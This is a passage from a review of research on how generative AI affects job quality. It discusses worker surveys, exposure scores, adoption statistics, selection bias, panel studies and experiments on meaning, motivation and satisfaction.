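Researchers can also ask workers which tasks they want AI to do. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University collected ratings from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The ratings covered 844 computer-based tasks, and workers rated only tasks they knew. Each worker first gave a short spoken interview and considered whether they enjoyed the task and feared for their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

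The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. In 69% of cases, workers who favoured automation said they wanted to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was modest (−0.28), so enjoyment alone doesn't reliably predict which tasks people want to keep.

Asking whether workers want AI to do a task "completely" misses the many ways people and AI can share it. Shao and colleagues therefore created the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement.

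| Level | Definition | Worker's answer: how much collaboration would the task need? |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI does the task entirely on its own | None |
| H2 | AI needs minimal human input to do it best | Limited |
| H3 | AI and the person are equal partners and do better than either alone | Moderate |
| H4 | AI needs human input to complete the task | Considerable |
| H5 | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | Essential |

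H3 was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation that mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts which level was feasible for each task. The workers and experts agreed on 26.9% of tasks, and on another 47.5% the workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. The experts gave their ratings in early 2025 and would probably choose lower levels for many tasks now, which would widen the gap between them and the workers.

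Shao and colleagues interpret the answers as the level of involvement workers *want*, but the question asks how much collaboration would be *needed*. A copywriter may love writing slogans and know that AI could produce usable ones alone. Her honest answer is "none", which would then count as being happy to leave the task to AI. Anyone who uses the scale should ask separately what the task needs and how much of it the worker would like to do.

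A high level on the scale does not guarantee a good job either, because the insurance employee who approves AI summaries all day might count as essential to the task. Shao and colleagues stress that higher levels are not inherently better.

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked what makes people want to get rid of a task. They collected 620 ratings from 202 US workers, covering 171 tasks from the workers' own occupations. Five statements measured how pointless a task felt, for example that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing it. Answers to the five statements were consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha = 0.88). The idea comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, who wrote about jobs that seem useless even to the people who do them.

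When one task felt one standard deviation more pointless than another, workers rated their wish to have AI do it 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also rated the human involvement it would need 0.22 points lower. Workers' mood may explain some of this link, because they answered all these questions in one sitting.

Ratings can differ a lot within one job. The same nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less so. People who draft legal documents also tended to find that task pointless. Yet a doctor may rely on the nurse's records that evening, and Ghia and colleagues also note that tasks that seem pointless can serve important functions. They recommend automating such tasks reliably rather than abolishing them. Each worker rated only about three tasks, however, so the study cannot show what anyone's week would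 look like after AI took over the pointless ones.

### Whether AI suits the tasks people enjoy

Workers would like AI to take over dull tasks, but those may not be the tasks AI can do. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this with the same 171 tasks, from 22 occupations. The 202 workers answered 33 questions about each task they rated, covering creativity, freedom, happiness, relationships and other aspects of meaningful work. Ranjit and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4o answer the same questions in the role of a worker, for 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations.

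The researchers used the model's answers to compare 3,179 computer-based tasks that AI is likely to affect with 2,349 that it is not. They divided the tasks by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do, which here came from matching patents to tasks. The answers differed clearly between the two groups on seven of the 33 questions.

| Feature of the task | Difference on a five-point scale (exposed minus not exposed) | Effect size in SD |
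|---|---|---|
| Needs new ideas or creativity | +0.29 | +0.23 |
| Makes the worker feel happy | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Freedom in how to do it | +0.11 | +0.19 |
| Gives social support | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Builds relationships | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Needs awareness of others' emotions | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 | −0.18 |

Exposed tasks include an art director's first layout, but not counselling a student. The differences are small, but they go against the common expectation that AI will mostly take over routine work. They also suggest that a job could become more sociable but less creative.

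The weak point is that the ratings come from a model, not from workers. Ranjit and colleagues checked this more carefully than most by repeating the analysis with only the human ratings of the 171 tasks. The results agreed on six of the seven features. The exception was creativity, which had shown the largest difference in the table. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that the workers underestimated how novel their tasks were. But these workers had said that they knew the tasks very well, and the study was meant to find out how tasks seem to the people who do them. The workers' answers therefore deserve more weight than the model's where they disagree, which makes the finding on creativity doubtful.

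Another check provides less support for GPT-4o's ratings than it appears to. Adding them to the workers' ratings raised a standard measure of agreement between raters from 0.63 to 0.74. But when Ranjit and colleagues shuffled the model's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks, agreement still rose by 0.079, nearly three-quarters of the 0.108 increase from the real ratings. The model also differed from a typical worker by 1.1 points on the five-point scale. Workers differed from one another almost as much, and random differences largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias would not. If GPT-4o tends to describe any writing or design task as joyful and creative, and patents mark the same tasks as exposed, the pattern in the table could appear even if workers felt otherwise. Model ratings are a cheap way to choose which tasks to ask workers about, but they can't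 replace workers' own ratings.

Estimates for whole occupations have changed in the same direction. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of exposure estimates for the same 417 occupations. The 2013 set gives the probability that computers could take over each occupation. The 2023 set gives the share of each occupation's tasks on which a language model with suitable software could at least halve the time needed. The paper compares both sets with an index of job satisfaction and meaning, which averages the share of workers who were satisfied and the share who said their work makes the world a better place.

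With the 2013 estimates, the index was about 17 percentage points lower at full exposure than at no exposure, and exposure explained 27% of the variation between occupations. With the 2023 estimates, the index was about 5 points higher at full exposure, but exposure explained only 1% of the variation. O'Neill and colleagues say that the old relationship weakens or even reverses. Because exposure explains so little in the 2023 estimates, it is safer to say that the relationship has disappeared and that satisfying jobs are now about as exposed as unsatisfying ones.

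Both comparisons use the same satisfaction data, from a survey that the pay-data company Payscale ran between June 2013 and June 2015. They differ in their estimates of what machines could do, and those estimates also define exposure differently. O'Neill and colleagues therefore have not found that anyone's job got better or worse. A teacher's work, for example, may not have changed even if the occupation moved up the list.

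Exposure also differs from use. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, in December 2024 and January 2025. In Korea, occupations with higher exposure adopted AI more and saved more time, so the estimates are informative about averages. They are much less informative about which tasks shrink in a particular job, because that depends on who decides which tasks to give to AI. The grant writer might keep the drafting and give AI the expense forms, even if AI is better at drafting. Her director might do the opposite, to send out more applications. The exposure score for grant writers would be the same either way, but her average fulfilment could be 0.62 or 0.44.

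## Measuring AI use and comparing users with non-users

Exposure scores don't show who uses AI. To find out whether AI makes jobs better or worse, researchers have to measure who uses it and how much, then compare users' jobs with non-users' jobs. Both steps can go wrong, because people disagree about what counts as using AI, and users tended to have different jobs from non-users even before they started using it.

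### Exposure scores, self-reports and software records

Researchers can measure AI in a job by using an exposure score for the occupation, asking the worker, or counting what the software records. The table shows how these methods could give different results for four invented workers.

| Worker | Exposure of the occupation | Worker's own answer | Employer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital clerk whose employer blocks AI programs | High | No use | No use |
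| A grant writer who uses a private account on her phone | High | Several hours a week | No use |
| A translator who thinks of her program as translation software, not AI | High | No use | Every document |
| A parcel driver whose routes come from an AI system | Low | No use | Every route |

The exposure score is misleading for the clerk, who can't use AI, and for the driver, who works under it all day. The workers' own answers miss the translator and the driver, and the employer's records miss the grant writer. The driver is the hardest to classify because he doesn't use AI, but his employer uses it to direct him. Questions about algorithmic management suit him better than a question about AI use, so a survey needs both.

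In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of measure for the United States. They couldn't ask each worker about thousands of possible tasks, so they identified her occupation, looked up its ten most important tasks in a government database, and asked which of them she regularly does and which she uses generative AI for. About 5,000 people answered each of the survey's four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

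Exposure scores accounted for between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI adoption between occupations, depending on which set of scores Bick and colleagues used. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than expected from their scores, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Adoption also varied widely among people who do the same work. Two in five of the detailed tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but none exceeded 70%.

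Records from AI companies differed from the survey and from one another. Bick and colleagues compared their results with published classifications of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. Much of the difference seems to come from how conversations are classified. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations whose official task list includes editing. For example, a lawyer drafting a contract may ask a chatbot to tighten a paragraph, but the classifier has only that paragraph and no information about the larger task.

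Company records have another gap, which matters more for studying job quality. They cover only people who use the product, so they provide no comparison group.

### How many people use AI at work

In January and February 2026, 43.0% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, but AI use took up only 5.2% of all work hours. Both figures come from the St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026), which draws on the same survey as Bick and colleagues. If users work about as many hours as everybody else, they spend roughly 12% of their working time with AI, or just under five hours in a 40-hour week. In Britain, 36.3% of workers used AI, but the share of work hours spent using it was only about half that in the US.

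FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), from the same bank's data service, shows that adoption has since risen a little, to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog reports that the share of hours is also rising steadily, so 5.2% is probably now an underestimate.

Other surveys produce different numbers because they ask different questions. Gallup asks about artificial intelligence in general, which it defines as a computer doing or enhancing a task a person would normally do. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports Gallup's results for the spring. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares surveys of workers and firms, and TechInformed summarises the note's explanation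 of why they differ.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRED | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Spring 2026 | 45% |
| Lazer and colleagues | Workers who use AI at least monthly | Summer 2026 | 45% |
| Semafor | Workers who use AI in their job | Spring 2026 | 52% |
| Semafor | Workers who use AI daily | Spring 2026 | 15% |
| Allen | Firms that have adopted AI | End of 2025 | 18% |
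| TechInformed | Workers whose firms have adopted AI | Late 2025 | 78% |

The figures in the last two rows come from separate surveys, but both could be right. Suppose a town has nine shops with five staff each and an insurer with 155, and only the insurer has adopted AI. Then 10% of the town's firms have adopted AI, and about 78% of its workers work for a firm that has. Most of the insurer's staff might still never use it. The Federal Reserve note also mentions that survey answers may depend on how much use respondents think is worth reporting and on their wish to give a respectable answer.

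An adoption rate doesn't show how concentrated AI use is. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers said AI saves them at least eight hours a week, and these workers accounted for more than half of the hours saved. A yes-or-no question about AI use would group them with someone who once asked a chatbot to reword an email. Researchers studying job quality should therefore ask how often people use AI, for roughly how many hours, and whether their employer requires it.

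### What surveys of whole populations have found

Most of the broad surveys have found little connection between AI and how people feel about their jobs. Nikolova and colleagues summarise two of them. Giuntella and colleagues used German data that follow the same people over many years but stop in 2020. They found that AI exposure was largely unrelated to job and life satisfaction and may have improved satisfaction with health, but people who worked directly with AI reported slightly lower well-being. In Finland, Bryson and colleagues found no link between how intensively people use AI and their job satisfaction, though more intensive users were slightly more engaged in their work.

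The two German results can both be true because they come from different measures. The exposure scores cover whole occupations, while the workers who report working directly with AI are a smaller group who may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Two analyses of almost 5,000 British employees gave contrasting results for AI software. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Does technology use impact UK workers' quality of life?* (2024) found that quality of life was higher among people who often use laptops, smartphones and messaging tools, and lower among people who often use wearables, robots or AI software. In the other analysis, Soffia, who led that research, and colleagues found that employees who use AI software report more autonomy and more meaningful work, but feel less secure in their jobs. The institute's other work found no association between AI software use and its measure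 of capabilities.

These British results are correlations from a single survey. Like the capability results, they may therefore reflect differences between warehouse and office jobs rather than effects of the technology.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, tried to get around this problem with Eurofound's 2024 survey. Only 12% of workers had used generative AI for their job, and the share ranged from under 3% to about a quarter across the 35 countries. Henseke used these differences to look for effects of AI on tasks. If AI changes what accountants do, accountants in countries where many of them use it should report more lost or new tasks than accountants elsewhere. Henseke found no clear difference, but most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when few people had used generative AI for long.

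Research on industrial robots goes back further, and its findings are less positive. Nikolova and another group of colleagues compared European industries and found that work was less meaningful and workers had less autonomy in those with more robots. They measured robots for whole industries, so their results include people who work alongside a robot without operating it. A survey question about personal use would miss these people. Still, the effects of a welding robot that sets the pace of an assembly line are a poor guide to the effects of a chatbot that a worker can close.

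### Why users and non-users differ from the start

Employees who use AI say it makes them faster and more creative, but they are also more likely to already hold good jobs. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports these findings from the October 2026 release of the American Job Quality Study. Because users already tend to have better jobs, a simple comparison with non-users is unreliable, a problem researchers call selection.

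The distortion can be large. Suppose a supermarket chain employs 100 people in its head office, who rate their jobs 4 out of 5 on average, and 100 in a warehouse, who rate theirs 3. Eighty people use AI in the head office and 20 in the warehouse, and it makes no difference to anybody's rating. The average rating is then 3.8 among users (80 people averaging 4 and 20 averaging 3) and 3.2 among non-users. A newspaper could accurately report that AI users are much happier at work, but the whole gap exists because more of them work in the head office.

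American workplaces have a similar divide. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which half of the workers who earn less than $50,000 and have no degree said they never use AI at work, while 80% of graduates use it at least occasionally. Groundwork is an advocacy group that wants to draw attention to inequality, but its figures are consistent with the other surveys.

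The supermarket's analysts could solve their problem by comparing users and non-users within each department. Real surveys similarly adjust for occupation, pay and education, but these adjustments do not remove differences in attitude. Suh and Oh, for example, found that motivated Korean workers were more likely to adopt AI even after adjusting for such factors.

Selection is especially likely to bias comparisons of autonomy between AI users and non-users. Henseke found that people in highly exposed occupations are more likely to use AI where employees have a say in workplace decisions. Bick and colleagues likewise noticed that occupations that use AI more than their exposure scores implied tend to have a lot of autonomy. If workers who can organise their own day are more likely to try AI, a survey will find more autonomy among AI users, as Soffia's team did, even if AI did not increase anyone's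 autonomy.

Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) found that Americans who think a machine is likely to take their job within five years are 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. Using AI may have made them fear for their jobs, or that fear may have led them to learn it. Either could explain higher insecurity among AI users.

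### Following the same people

A panel survey can remove much of the selection bias, because researchers can compare each person with their own earlier answers. Here are invented scores for how engaged four accountants feel at work, on a scale from 1 to 5. None of them used AI in 2025, and Hana and Luis started in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana (started using AI) | 4.5 | 4.3 | −0.2 |
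| Luis (started using AI) | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Greta (did not) | 3.4 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| Omar (did not) | 3.2 | 3.1 | −0.1 |

AI users' engagement scores fell by 0.1 while non-users' scores fell by 0.2, so the users did 0.1 better than their colleagues. That is a fairer estimate than the firm would have got by surveying its accountants only in 2026, when users scored 1.1 points higher (4.2 against 3.1), or by looking only at the change in users' scores, which would have suggested that AI lowered their engagement by 0.1.

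The share of US employees whom Gallup classes as engaged has dropped below 30% for the first time in 15 years (Harter, 2026, *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*). An American company that introduced AI this year and compared only its own engagement scores before and after could easily mistake this national decline for an effect of the software.

The estimate of 0.1 still depends on the assumption that, without AI, Hana and Luis would have changed as Greta and Omar did. If Hana got a better manager in the same month as her AI account, following her over time cannot separate the manager's effect from the AI's.

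Makridis used a much larger panel of 33,743 American workers, whom Gallup questioned between 2023 and early 2026, more than 60% of them at least twice. Makridis compared frequent users, who use AI daily or a few times a week, with people who use it once a year or less. The engagement score averages the answers to four questions about whether employees know what their employer expects of them, can do what they do best, have someone who encourages their development, and feel that their opinions count.

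Employees also said whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI. The table shows the difference in standard deviations (SD) between the answers of frequent AI users and those of people who hardly use AI, with and without such a plan.

| | No clear plan | Clear plan | Difference | Difference when following the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −0.014 | +0.199 | +0.213 | +0.064 |
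| Burnout | +0.115 | +0.041 | −0.074 | Close to zero |
| Job satisfaction | −0.054 | +0.090 | +0.144 | Not clearly different from zero |

Makridis writes that a clear plan tends to reverse the links between AI use and both engagement and burnout. Only the link with engagement reverses, and it starts from almost exactly zero. Frequent users with a clear plan are still slightly more burned out than people who hardly use AI, but the gap is smaller than it is without a plan.

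The last column matters more because it compares workers with their own earlier answers. In that comparison, Makridis found that the advantage of a clear plan shrank to 0.064 SD for engagement, about as small as the effect of the AI label in the slogan experiment. For burnout and satisfaction no reliable difference remained, so the original gaps probably came partly from happier people working at better-organised employers. Frequent users also rated the productivity gains from AI 1.11 SD higher than people who hardly use it, but that gap shrank to between 0.18 and 0.39 SD when Makridis followed the same people over time.

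The difference stayed larger among people who changed employers. For them, frequent AI use without a clear plan was associated with burnout 0.27 SD higher, and most of that gap disappeared where there was a clear plan. Changing employers is a useful test because a person's whole working environment changes while her personality stays the same. But the results come from fewer than 4,000 answers, and people who leave a job because it exhausted them may not be typical. Gallup did not record who the employers were, so Makridis inferred the moves from sudden drops in reported job tenure.

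Employees also judge for themselves whether a plan is "clear", so two colleagues at the same company could give opposite answers. Employees who had received meaningful feedback in the previous week were more likely to say that their organisation had a clear plan, so the question may partly measure good management. Researchers could check the answers by asking several people in each workplace or by reading the plan.

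Makridis works for Gallup, among other institutions, and used Gallup's data. Gallup sells advice to employers on management and on adopting AI, so the conclusion that AI works best under clear and trusted managers suits its business. This doesn't justify dismissing the study, which openly reports how much the results shrink under stricter tests, but it is a reason for another team to repeat the analysis, preferably with questions about autonomy and meaning.

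### Why the average differences are so small

One possible reason AI seems to make so little difference is that most people don't use it much. Suppose AI made the hours people spend with it a full point worse on a five-point scale, and people rated their jobs by averaging over all their hours. With AI taking up 5.2% of hours, the national average would fall by only 0.05 points, and the average among users by about 0.12. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that even in organisations that have adopted AI, only about one employee in ten strongly agrees that it has transformed how work gets done.

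Light use probably explains most of Henseke's result, since so few Europeans used AI in 2024. That explanation is less convincing for Finland, where Bryson and colleagues compared people by how intensively they use AI. Heavier users were no less satisfied, though they should have been if harm increased with hours of use.

AI may also affect people who never use it, which would make them a poor comparison group. In Gans's model, a translator finds less meaning in her work just because she knows that a capable machine exists. If users and non-users both lose 0.2 SD of meaning, comparing them would show no effect. Exposure scores help here because they let researchers compare whole occupations, including non-users, before and after AI arrives.

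Averages can also be small because gains and losses cancel out. In Makridis's comparison of different people, frequent AI use goes with lower job satisfaction where there is no clear plan (−0.054 SD) and higher satisfaction where there is one (+0.090 SD). If three in eight frequent users had a clear plan, the average difference would be exactly zero. Makridis's results from following the same people make the evidence that a plan causes this difference weak, but other factors could plausibly separate those who gain from those who lose. Henseke cites a Danish study by Holm and Lorenz, from before generative AI, which linked AI to better use of skills in highly skilled jobs, but to a tighter pace and less autonomy where AI directs workers instead of informing them. Researchers should therefore report how many people's jobs improved and how many got worse, as well as the average.

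Broad survey questions make real changes harder to find. The British quality-of-life results come from the EQ-5D-3L, a health questionnaire that asks about walking, washing and dressing, everyday activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. AI software is unlikely to affect people's ability to dress themselves. Job satisfaction is more relevant, but it also covers pay, colleagues and commuting. Changes do appear in answers to more specific questions. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching for information and writing than before they used AI, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

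An imprecise question about AI use distorts the comparison just as much. If a fifth of the people a survey counts as users don't use AI, and a fifth of those it counts as non-users do, a true gap of 0.20 SD between users and non-users would appear as 0.12 SD.

A staff survey may miss the people AI has hurt most, because they have lost their jobs. If eight of an agency's ten translators rate their jobs 4 out of 5 and the other two rate them 2, the average is 3.6. If the agency then buys a translation system and dismisses those two, the average rises to 4.0, although nobody's job has improved. This kind of selection may already be happening. Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026) reports Gallup data in which employees who don't use AI are significantly more likely to lose their jobs in layoffs, especially in technology.

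Makridis's panel has this gap too, because the analysis includes only people in work. A translator who loses her job to AI drops out of the results just when AI has affected her most. Researchers can avoid this by continuing to survey people after they leave, asking why they left, and having them rate any new job on the same questions as the old one. They could then publish results for everyone who was in the occupation at the start, alongside results for those still in it.

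## Testing the effect by experiment

Even a panel survey can't separate the effect of AI from that of a new manager who arrives in the same month. Researchers can solve this problem by choosing at random who gets AI. Suppose the supermarket chain gives AI to 100 of its 200 employees this way. In both the group with AI and the group without it, about half the people will come from the head office, where people rate their jobs 4, and half from the warehouse, where they rate them 3. If AI makes no difference, both groups will average about 3.5, so a gap too big to be chance must come from AI. Random selection also balances ambition, curiosity and everything else that the survey didn't measure.

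However, random assignment determines who can use AI, not who does, and the comparison becomes less reliable if more people drop out of one group than the other. The results also apply only to the situation the researchers set up. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that laboratory experiments are better at isolating why an effect occurs, while field experiments are better at capturing how people behave in real jobs. Most experiments on how AI-assisted work feels have been short and took place outside workplaces.

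### Giving people access to AI

The best-known experiment dates from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang paid 453 marketers, grant writers, managers and other professionals to do two 20-to-30-minute writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the second one. The others signed up for an unrelated program, so that both groups had the same inconvenience.

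In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, people with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40% faster, and graders rated their texts 18% higher. Their job satisfaction was also 0.47 SD higher. Noy and Zhang measured this by asking people after each task how much they had enjoyed it, on a scale from 1 to 10 (working paper, March 2023), which is much narrower than job satisfaction in a national survey. Participants also earned the same for a text of the same quality however long it took, so finishing early raised their hourly pay, whereas an employee who finishes a report early is usually given another one to write.

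The 0.47 SD is the effect of *offering* ChatGPT. About 80% of those offered it used it, but so did 10–20% of the other group, so the offer raised use by only 60 to 70 percentage points. If the offer affected enjoyment only through use, the effect on those who used ChatGPT because of the offer was 0.47 divided by about 0.65, or roughly 0.7 SD.

When Noy and Zhang surveyed the participants again after two weeks and after two months, the difference had disappeared. They attribute the original difference to people's first experience of a new technology. But the follow-up could hardly have shown whether the pleasure of using AI wears off. After two weeks, 34% of the ChatGPT group were using it in their jobs, compared with 18% of the other group. With a gap of 16 points, even a lasting gain of 0.7 SD for every user would put the ChatGPT group's average only about 0.11 SD above the other group's,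 which is too small a difference to detect reliably with some 400 people.

Newer evidence on enjoyment is consistent with the first result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that undergraduates who could use AI to study a topic and write an essay enjoyed the learning more than those who could not.

### Trials in real workplaces

Workplace trials mostly measure speed and output, but a few have also recorded data about the workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant. Their data covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. Productivity rose, customer sentiment improved, and staff turnover fell. Customer sentiment matters for job quality as well as for sales, because agents deal with customers all day.

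The company introduced the assistant in stages, without randomizing the order, which let the researchers compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. This comparison is fair if the order of the rollout was unrelated to how the agents were doing. If a company starts with its best-run teams, turnover will look lower among AI users even if the assistant has no effect.

Turnover is harder to compare in a staged rollout because only people who haven't quit can receive the software. Suppose 100 new agents start in January, 20 of them quit by the end of March, and the other 80 get the assistant in April. Those 80 can evidently tolerate the job, so they would probably quit less often than the January group did, even if the assistant had no effect. A fairer comparison is with agents who have also lasted three months but are still waiting for the assistant.

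The fall in turnover indicates that the assistant improved job satisfaction, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). That is plausible, but turnover might also have fallen because agents earned larger bonuses or because the company dismissed fewer of them for poor results. A short survey of the agents would help distinguish these explanations.

The survey in an experiment should ask questions that workers with and without the AI can both answer. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in the customer service operation of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. In its survey of agents, 64% agreed that the assistant's suggestions were good and 77% that they made service faster. Agents also responded to the statement that the suggestions "make me more motivated to participate in work". Only agents who have the assistant can answer this,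 and they have to guess how motivated they would be without it. It would be better to ask agents in both groups how motivated they are and compare the averages.

Small studies can show why people like or dislike a tool, even if they can't give reliable averages. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, followed 22 software developers at SAP for four days, with controlled sessions at the beginning and end and normal work in between. The developers were generally satisfied with AI, especially for monotonous and repetitive tasks. Automatic code suggestions and a chat assistant each reduced their perceived workload, but the benefit shrank when they used both on the same task. Taking part also made the developers more aware of how they used AI and more deliberate about it. Employers who repeatedly survey their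 staff about AI may therefore change how people use it.

### Copying from AI and working with it

Few people use AI for everything, so it matters how they feel when they return to working without it. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did a task such as writing a performance review or brainstorming ideas, with or without AI, and then did a different task unaided. AI improved their work on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the next one.

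The team described the psychological effects in an article for managers, available from the American Association for Physician Leadership as *Research*. When people moved from working with AI to working alone, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed roughly steady among people who worked without AI throughout. AI users also felt less in control while using it, but their sense of control recovered when they worked alone.

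These percentages describe changes from one task to the next, so they don't show that AI users ended up worse off than the others. Suppose AI users' motivation fell from 5.0 to 4.45, a drop of 11%, while everyone else's stayed at 4.45. The AI users would have had a temporary lift and finished as motivated as the others. To show that AI did lasting harm, researchers have to compare the two groups' ratings of the unaided task.

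Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes the results of a 2026 experiment by Yidan Yin and three colleagues. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did two writing tasks similar to their usual work. For the first task, one group wrote unaided, another developed their own ideas with AI, and a third copied and pasted the AI's answer. Everyone did the second task unaided.

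After the first task, people who had copied felt almost 20% less ownership of the text than people who had written unaided, and rated their own abilities and the meaningfulness of the work almost 10% lower. But they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. After the second task, they were 21% less satisfied with the result than people who had written unaided both times, and they still rated their own abilities and the meaningfulness of the work lower. People who had developed their own ideas with AI gave much the same ratings as people who had worked alone.

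A survey that measured only enjoyment, straight after the first task, would have recorded copying from AI as an improvement. The enjoyment of copying also helps to explain why ChatGPT users in Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment enjoyed their task. A third of them said they submitted ChatGPT's text unedited, and most of the others made only superficial changes.

Penn State's percentages are hard to compare with other results because, like the Job Diagnostic Survey's multiplied scores, they depend on how a scale numbers its answers. Effect sizes do not depend on that numbering.

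According to Penn State, the lasting drop in confidence and meaning suggests that returning to unaided work does not easily undo the harm. However, the whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so the researchers observed the drop only for minutes. They also told people to copy, which could be unpleasant in itself. An employee who chooses to paste in a routine reply to get on with something better may feel differently.

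*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses among 408 participants. People who did a task with AI found the work less meaningful and felt less ownership of the result than people who did it manually. The effects were weaker among those who were very satisfied with their jobs. If this holds in real workplaces, introducing AI may do the most harm where people are already unhappy with their jobs.

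### Who does the creative part

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested more directly whether it matters which parts of a task people do themselves. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT the next. For the second story, they randomly divided the students into three groups.

| Group | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
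|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI does them and the student approves | AI does them and the student approves |
| Human Creativity | The student does them alone | AI does them and the student approves |
| Copilot | The student and AI work together | The student and AI work together |

All three groups took about the same time, so leaving everything to AI was no faster than the other ways of using it. Students in the Human Confirmation group were the least satisfied with both the writing process and the AI's help. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their flexibility to achieve what they wanted at 4.31 with AI and 5.10 for the story they had written without it. The other two groups showed no comparable drop.

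The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the change in satisfaction ratings between the two days did not clearly differ between the groups. The essays students wrote afterwards give some further support. Students who could only approve the AI's work expressed less pride in their stories and a weaker sense of partnership with the AI. One felt "super removed from the content of the story".

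Hosanagar and Ahn expect these differences in satisfaction to outlast improvements in AI, because they think people want control over creative work. They are probably only partly right. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, and some complained that its stories were "generic" and "flat". A better model would remove that complaint, but it might not remove the feeling that the story belonged to someone else.

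Zhang and Amos (2026) tested a similar idea by describing jobs to participants. They first interviewed digital artists, then ran three experiments with 157, 166 and 379 Americans, according to a summary by Nikolova and colleagues. They described three ways of working: creating everything oneself, writing prompts for an AI system, or "mending" what the AI produced. Participants thought both kinds of AI work would be less meaningful than creating everything themselves. The difference was largest among people who value work for its own sake.

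The Basel translator spends all day correcting machine translations. Swiss linguists who had done this work, called post-editing, rated it as less creative and less enjoyable than translating, so in this case people's experience of real jobs agrees with the judgements of imagined ones.

In a 2022 vignette study that Nikolova and colleagues describe, Sadeghian and Hassenzahl asked 104 people to imagine organising a large company meeting with either a human colleague or an AI system. Some imagined preparing the content, and others had a more routine organising role. In both roles, participants found the work less meaningful and motivating with AI, and they tended to see the AI as a subordinate or a tool.

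The comparison is with a human colleague, so part of the loss may be the loss of company. The result therefore doesn't show that AI makes a job worse for someone who used to work alone. Adding a third group who imagine doing the same work alone would separate the effect of losing a colleague from the effect of using AI.

Sadeghian and colleagues (2024) later compared ways of working with AI. People expected work to be more meaningful when they dealt directly with the AI, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the result, and less meaningful when they only monitored an automated system. This fits the results for students and professionals who actually used AI. It also suggests that accountability alone is not enough to make work meaningful. The insurance employee who approves two hundred summaries a day may be accountable for all of them while taking little part in producing them.

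### When only the label changes

In all of these experiments, AI changed what people did or imagined doing. In the slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues, everyone did the same task and only the label, human or AI, varied. Participants came from nationally representative American and Dutch samples and rated how meaningful the task was from 1 to 7 before and after judging the slogans.

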